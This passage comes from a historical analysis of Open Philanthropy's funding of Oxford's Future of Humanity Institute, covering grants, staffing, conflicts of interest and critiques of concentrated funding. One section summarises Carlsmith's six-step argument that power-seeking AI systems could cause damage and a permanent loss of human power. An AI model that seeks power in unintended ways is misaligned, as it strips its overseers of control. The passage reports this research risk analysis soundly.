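The largest grant of the period, Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million for early-career programmes, is harder to explain because it was to go through the University of Oxford itself. The university may have allowed it during one of the periods when it had agreed to ease the freeze. Alternatively, the freeze may have applied to new donors but not to a continuing arrangement, or some of the money may have been for doctoral students, whom FHI could support without employing them. Public records do not show which explanation is right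 or how much of the grant FHI spent.

The obstacles prevented FHI from expanding its Covid-19 forecasting. Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that made forecasts during the first wave, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world, with warnings about a possible second wave. Ough reports that a philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire software engineers from outside. The first version had already provided analysis for officials in several governments and attracted 10,000 users a day, so this was a fairly clear case of FHI being unable to do useful work for which it had been offered money.

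### What the money bought

In 2017 Open Philanthropy listed six questions it meant to ask about FHI later. It did not publish answers, but some are clear from what happened afterward.

The first was whom FHI had hired and what they had produced. FHI's most important hire was probably Dafoe, who arrived in 2017 to set up the AI governance programme, partly funded by that year's grant. The group went on to advise politicians and propose policies, including a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The team survived FHI's closure because it had already left. A funder interested in building a field would count that as a success, even though FHI lost its largest team.

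Two of the research scholars also worked with Owain Evans, a researcher at FHI, on a benchmark of AI truthfulness that major developers still use, according to Ough. The benchmark consists of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Larger language models at first tended to do worse on it, because they had learned to imitate human errors more closely. Some of FHI's other achievements came too early to credit to the grants. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which now underlies the leading language models. But the paper that introduced the method to modern AI systems came out in June 2017, only three months after the general support grant.

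Open Philanthropy also wanted to know what FHI's most important research had been. The strongest candidate is *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's March 2020 book, which was the first full-length account of existential risk for general readers. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations the following year. The book is some evidence against the worry that FHI's best work came from Bostrom. But Ord had worked at FHI for more than a decade, so he might well have written it without Open Philanthropy's support.

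Beckstead had hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output. In 2019 Bostrom published a widely discussed paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate any civilization that lacked the right kind of global coordination. His next major book, *Deep Utopia*, appeared in 2024. This is a respectable record, but it doesn't show that the grants increased his output.

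The evidence on FHI's collaboration with AI companies is encouraging. FHI's researchers were still publishing papers with colleagues at DeepMind in 2020 and 2021, including one on what gives an AI system an incentive to manipulate people. Many former staff later worked for AI companies, which spread FHI's ideas but also let the companies recruit people whom a charitable funder had helped to train.

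Piers Millett's work is hard to separate from his colleagues'. He wrote *Future Proof* (2021), a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, with ten co-authors. It recommended that the government appoint a chief risk officer and keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. FHI's biosecurity team had grown by then, and two other members, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, had accepted invitations to present their work to Parliament. The 2016 grant to hire Millett therefore seems to have helped start a team, a good return on a small sum, but other grants paid for much of what followed.

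Apart from the $200,000 for its companion charity, FHI's known large awards from funders other than Open Philanthropy predate the 2017 grant. This is a poor measure of what donors thought of FHI, because the fundraising freeze limited its ability to seek or accept their money. Still, FHI did not gain a wider group of major funders, although Open Philanthropy had initially hoped to put it on a more secure footing.

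Nobody has published an account of whether the extra reserves helped. They may have let FHI make firm job offers and keep researchers on between grants while it grew rapidly before 2020. But after that, FHI needed the faculty's agreement to hire anyone or renew a contract, however much money it had.

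## How funder and institute influenced each other after the grants

Most of FHI's growth after 2017 was in subjects that Open Philanthropy wanted people to study. Open Philanthropy may have steered the institute towards these subjects, or it may have paid for work FHI already hoped to do. Ideas and people also moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy. By 2021, Open Philanthropy's staff were writing long reports on questions that FHI had helped establish as research topics.

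### From funder to institute

The best evidence that Open Philanthropy shaped FHI comes from its first grant to the institute. Open Philanthropy wrote that hiring Piers Millett, for his expertise in biosecurity, would address "what we view as a key staffing need for FHI". By paying to fill a gap it had identified, it clearly influenced FHI's staffing. But FHI was already interested in biosecurity. According to Sandberg, its staff were in Berlin for a workshop on the subject at the German Foreign Ministry in September 2014, two years before the grant. It isn't publicly known which side first suggested the post.

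The same is true of AI governance and training, which received much of the 2018 award. In 2016, before Open Philanthropy gave it general support, FHI helped set up a research centre on AI strategy. Sandberg says FHI turned to governance because FHI itself concluded that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since someone would still have to make developers use it. He says the Research Scholars Programme began because applicants for FHI's jobs tended to be too narrowly focused and uninterested in connecting their work with other people's. These reasons are sensible, but Sandberg wrote them years later, and they match what the funder wanted.

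Open Philanthropy probably influenced FHI mostly by paying for more work on certain subjects, rather than by changing researchers' minds. FHI had many interests, and the ones Open Philanthropy funded grew fastest. Funding can shift an institute's focus this way even if no one already there changes their plans. For example, if ten researchers are split evenly between two subjects and a donor pays for ten more in one of them, that subject's share of the staff rises from 50% to 75%.

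The 2021 survey of economists about faster growth looks more like a commission. In a newsletter from about the same time, Open Philanthropy announced that Tom Davidson, one of its own researchers, had assessed whether AI could make the world economy grow much faster this century than in the past. The economists' answers would have given the funder an outside check on Davidson's work, much as Karnofsky had used a survey of AI researchers to check his 20-year forecast. But FHI had been surveying experts about the future of AI since 2011, so it was a natural choice for the job. The grant was also only about 0.15% of what Open Philanthropy committed to the institute.

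Sandberg's account is the main evidence that the funder did not set FHI's agenda. He writes that generous and unrestricted money from a foundation that shared FHI's mission left the institute "free to expand our research" in whatever ways its staff thought most useful. FHI did take up subjects that Open Philanthropy had not named in its grants. One programme, led by Robert Long, studied what sentient AI systems would mean for ethics and policy. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum.

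FHI's stated criteria for choosing topics also changed less than it might seem. In 2016 FHI wrote on its website that it pursued questions that were critically important, unduly neglected and possible to answer by some method, which is very close to Open Philanthropy's importance, neglectedness and tractability. But in FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom had already written that the institute favoured questions that were "amenable to analysis" and where new insights would bring the greatest payoff. FHI therefore had versions of two of the three criteria five years before GiveWell Labs existed. Sandberg credits effective altruism with making FHI think harder about where its work would make the most difference. Since Open Philanthropy drew on the same movement, the resemblance is poor evidence that the funder imposed its method.

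"Free" and "aligned" are hard to separate here, because an institute that shares its funder's goals will seldom find out how much disagreement the funder would tolerate. Sandberg doesn't describe a case in which FHI chose to use Open Philanthropy's money for something Open Philanthropy thought unwise, which would be needed to test his claim properly.

### From institute to funder

Open Philanthropy adopted some of FHI's vocabulary. It listed macrostrategy, FHI's word, among the purposes of the 2018 award. It described the survey of economists as part of its work on longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future matters as much as protecting people now. Sandberg calls this concern for the very long run a hallmark of FHI's thinking. But Open Philanthropy still files AI and biosecurity under global catastrophic risks, the wider category that Karnofsky preferred to existential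 risk in 2014. It also kept its own term "transformative AI", which FHI's governance team came to use.

Open Philanthropy also took up some of FHI's stranger interests. In *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*, Levine (2019) introduced Bastian Stern, who had been researching for Open Philanthropy whether people could ever settle other star systems. Stern acknowledged that this might seem far-fetched but said it had some relevance to evaluating the organization's work on the long term. The argument of "Astronomical Waste" depends on such settlement being possible, because otherwise the future would be much smaller. In a long interview about the organization's thinking, Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, later discussed Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. A grantmaker probably would not have come to these topics through global health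 work such as funding malaria nets, though Open Philanthropy's staff could also have met them through effective altruism.

Three people who moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy after 2016 provide firmer evidence.

| Name | Work at FHI | Work at Open Philanthropy | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | Research assistant | Research on risks to humanity's long-term future | September 2018 |
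| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Programme manager, then Director of Research | Head of biosecurity | After December 2017 |
| Lukas Finnveden | Research scholar | Research on reducing risks from AI | September 2022 |

Snyder-Beattie's move probably mattered most. He spent five years at FHI and helped develop its biosecurity programme, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, and he still represented the institute at a United Nations meeting on biological weapons in December 2017. Good Ventures records that after he had stepped down as Director of Research, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £20,000 towards his research costs and those of a group working on mathematical ecology. He now runs a fund that has given more than $260 million in over 140 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, which is nearly thirteen times everything Open Philanthropy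 committed to FHI under its own name. If his years at FHI shaped his view of which biological risks matter, the institute may have influenced how more money was spent than it ever received.

Finnveden's case shows influence running in both directions. Open Philanthropy hired him from a post as a research scholar at FHI, and it had been paying for much of the scholars programme, so it had helped to train its own recruit. That counts as a success for a strategy of enlarging the field, but it also took a researcher from an institute that could hardly hire replacements during the freeze.

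None of this proves that these people took FHI's conclusions with them. Carlsmith had also studied philosophy at Yale, Oxford and New York University, and people who already worried about humanity's long-run future were more likely to apply to FHI. Still, the institute was one of very few places that paid people to spend several years on these questions, and Open Philanthropy repeatedly hired from it.

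### Research inside the funder

In September 2018, two months after its largest grant to FHI, Open Philanthropy took on several research analysts. Carlsmith began with Bostrom's question about the speed of the takeoff, studying how fast the abilities of the most advanced AI systems would improve, using evidence from growth economics, evolutionary biology and the history of AI. Another analyst, Kathleen Finlinson, collected historical prices of computer hardware to compare them with progress in AI. She found this much harder than expected.

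Open Philanthropy lists Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* among its staff's key writings. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain and other biological quantities as points of comparison, and then asked when someone could afford that much. Bostrom had used a simpler version of this approach in a 1997 paper, predicting that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Sandberg notes that such forecasts depend heavily on estimates of how much computation the brain performs, and that they may fail if programmers find much more efficient methods.

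Carlsmith's report owes even more to FHI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for concern into six claims about what will happen by 2070, and judged each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
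3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability of all six steps at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. If the steps were equally likely, a total of 5% would mean a probability of about 61% for each, and a total of 10% about 68%, so a fairly small change of confidence in each step doubles the total. Carlsmith called his estimate subjective and highly unstable.

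In the report, Carlsmith took his definition of existential catastrophe from Toby Ord and a comparison of the speed of brains and computers from Bostrom. But he relied less than some earlier writers on a sudden jump in capability or on one system coming to dominate the world, and he tried to avoid describing AI systems as maximizers of a utility function. He also set out to answer objections that had appeared since the early work. Two of the critics he lists, Ben Garfinkel and Eric Drexler, had worked at FHI, so in this case the institute contributed both the original argument and some of the criticism that improved it. Carlsmith thanked Garfinkel for discussing parts of the argument with him, and his lighter reliance on a sudden jump addresses one of Garfinkel's main complaints.

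Open Philanthropy's research can't have begun as a replacement for FHI's, because the funder built up its research staff while FHI was expanding, and Cotra's and Carlsmith's projects were under way before or soon after the faculty froze FHI's hiring. In its first years, the work looks like a continuation of FHI's role by other people, some of whom had trained at the institute. Whether it continued or replaced that role mattered less after 2020, because Open Philanthropy could hire and FHI could not. Open Philanthropy also began paying newer organizations for similar work. It gave $188,558 to Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, for what it calls "worldview investigations", according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*. These are attempts to answer large, open-ended questions on which its choice of grants depends.

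The funder's reports covered only part of what FHI had done. Open Philanthropy needed answers it could use, such as a date or a probability, and its researchers tended to start from questions someone had already asked. FHI put much of its effort into finding new questions. Sandberg describes its method as spotting a neglected subject, showing that progress was possible and handing it on once others had taken it up. By that standard, the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith were a success for FHI, though they did not settle who would find the next neglected subject.

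Research inside a funder also lacks some independence. An employee who concluded that the danger from AI was slight would be telling colleagues that much of their programme was a mistake, whereas a university researcher would be disagreeing with a donor. Carlsmith published his reasoning step by step, so outsiders can look for bias in it, and his first estimate of 5% was hardly alarmist by the standards of his field. But an estimate deserves more checking when it supports the largest bets of the researcher's employer.

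### Beckstead and his former employer

Nick Beckstead investigated both of Open Philanthropy's main grants to FHI. Beckstead (2025) writes in *About Me* that he was a research fellow at the institute before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014. He had left FHI about three years before the 2017 grant and about four years before the much larger second grant.

There is no evidence that Beckstead stood to gain money from either grant. But he had chosen to work at FHI, shared its outlook and knew its staff, so he was likely to think well of it for reasons that had little to do with its recent performance. His personal knowledge of FHI was also his main qualification. An outsider, for example, would have had trouble judging whether Bostrom's neglect of junior staff was a failing or a sensible use of his time. In his 2017 investigation, Beckstead did report four serious reservations about FHI, which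 someone acting only out of loyalty might have left out.

The safeguards around Beckstead were weaker than they could have been. Karnofsky, one of the two people who had to approve grant recommendations in 2016, had been Beckstead's housemate and shared many of his views. Open Philanthropy reported no outside review of FHI's research like the one it commissioned for MIRI. FHI's staff read the published explanations of both grants before they appeared, a practice that helps a funder avoid factual errors but makes frank criticism more awkward.

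Readers also lost a way to judge the problem for themselves. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant, partly because sharing information took more effort than before. In August 2017 it generally stopped disclosing relationships publicly. The *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that Open Philanthropy also removed most old disclosures from its website because some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant. The current explanations of the FHI grants name Beckstead as the investigator but do not mention that he had worked at FHI.

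The policy still required investigators to tell the decision-makers about any relationship that might be relevant. Karnofsky and Tuna almost certainly knew about this one. Since Good Ventures was paying, the conflict was arguably theirs to knowingly accept. This is a good defence against a charge of deceiving the donors, but it doesn't help other people who relied on Open Philanthropy's judgment when deciding whether to give to FHI or work there.

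The rules are now more formal. In its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, Coefficient Giving asks investigators to keep a list of relationships, including close friends and previous employers, and to update it at least once a year. Its lawyers then recommend a remedy, such as telling the people who approve the grant, asking an independent reviewer to assess it, or taking the investigator off the grant. The policy would clearly cover a grant like the 2018 award, but it might not have changed the result, because so few people knew the subject that an independent reviewer might have been hard to find.

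### The case that concentrated funding narrows debate

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the fullest criticism of the field that Open Philanthropy funded. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a single "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. They used the term for a way of thinking that measures a catastrophe by how much future value it destroys, and that rests on utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism (the hope that people will use technology to overcome human limits). In a 2024 version of the paper, they added that most people do not hold these values, and that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risks.

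They also wanted researchers to separate the study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of extinction and from the question of what kind of society is best. Bostrom's term "existential risk" combines all three, since it covers both human extinction and a permanent tyranny that leaves everyone alive. Someone who wants to prevent extinction but doesn't want to settle the galaxy may endorse more than they intend by using the term.

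They supported the point about money with figures from Open Philanthropy's database. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for risks from AI (not all of it for existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks. Their figure for FHI, "over $14 million", matches the first three grants and leaves out about $6 million that came later. But even FHI's full $20.4 million would be only about 6% of the $332 million they counted. The concentration they described extended across the whole field, so a researcher who left FHI to escape it would probably have found the same funder elsewhere.

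These figures show that one funder was very large, but not that anyone changed or suppressed an opinion because of it. The main evidence for that is Cremer's own account of writing the paper. She said that senior scholars told her and her co-author in private that criticizing central figures in effective altruism might cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, and that some tried to prevent publication. She said she did not know whether their fears were justified.

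Fear of losing funding can narrow a debate even if the funder would never punish critics. If half of a field's researchers doubt its main approach, but worry about funding makes them publish their views half as often as the others, readers will see twice as much support as doubt even though opinion is evenly divided. This effect is very hard to measure because there is no record of the papers people decided not to write.

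Several facts count against the charge, at least as it applies to FHI. Cremer gave the institute as her academic affiliation when the paper came out, so FHI included one of its field's sharpest critics. A year later Open Philanthropy was still willing to pay for FHI's offices. Garfinkel attacked the classic arguments for AI risk while working at FHI, and Drexler challenged the assumption that advanced AI would take the form of a single agent. But they disagreed with Bostrom about how AI might develop, not about whether existential risk deserved such priority. Cremer and Kemp's complaint is mainly about disagreement over that priority, which was much rarer.

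Oxford narrowed the range of opinion as well. Sandberg says that outside faculty on appointment panels wanted recruits whose work other academics would understand, and that FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments from outside philosophy. He thinks the insistence on conventional academic careers also kept out people from under-represented groups. FHI's own practices may have had a similar effect. It hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30%. This let it take chances on unusual candidates, but it also gave junior researchers a reason to stay on good terms with whoever decided on extensions.

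The field also changed. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves, the first of them explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Their history and the later version of Cremer and Kemp's paper appeared in the same academic book. So critics could publish and other approaches did develop, but this doesn't show how much more criticism there would have been with a wider range of funders.

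William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, answered Cremer by offering to fund critical work on the movement's ideas. The offer was generous, but it would have made the critics depend on the same circle for money. Cremer wanted structural changes, such as breaking up the largest funding bodies and giving more people a say in their spending. She later complained that the movement had held an essay competition for its critics but adopted none of her suggestions.

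More donors would help only if they judged for themselves. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund briefly looked like a second major source of money for this field, but he put Beckstead in charge of it. Researchers whom Beckstead had turned down at Open Philanthropy would have had to apply to him there too. Coefficient Giving's recent turn towards other donors makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, but researchers who disagree with its staff gain little as long as the new donors follow that staff's advice.
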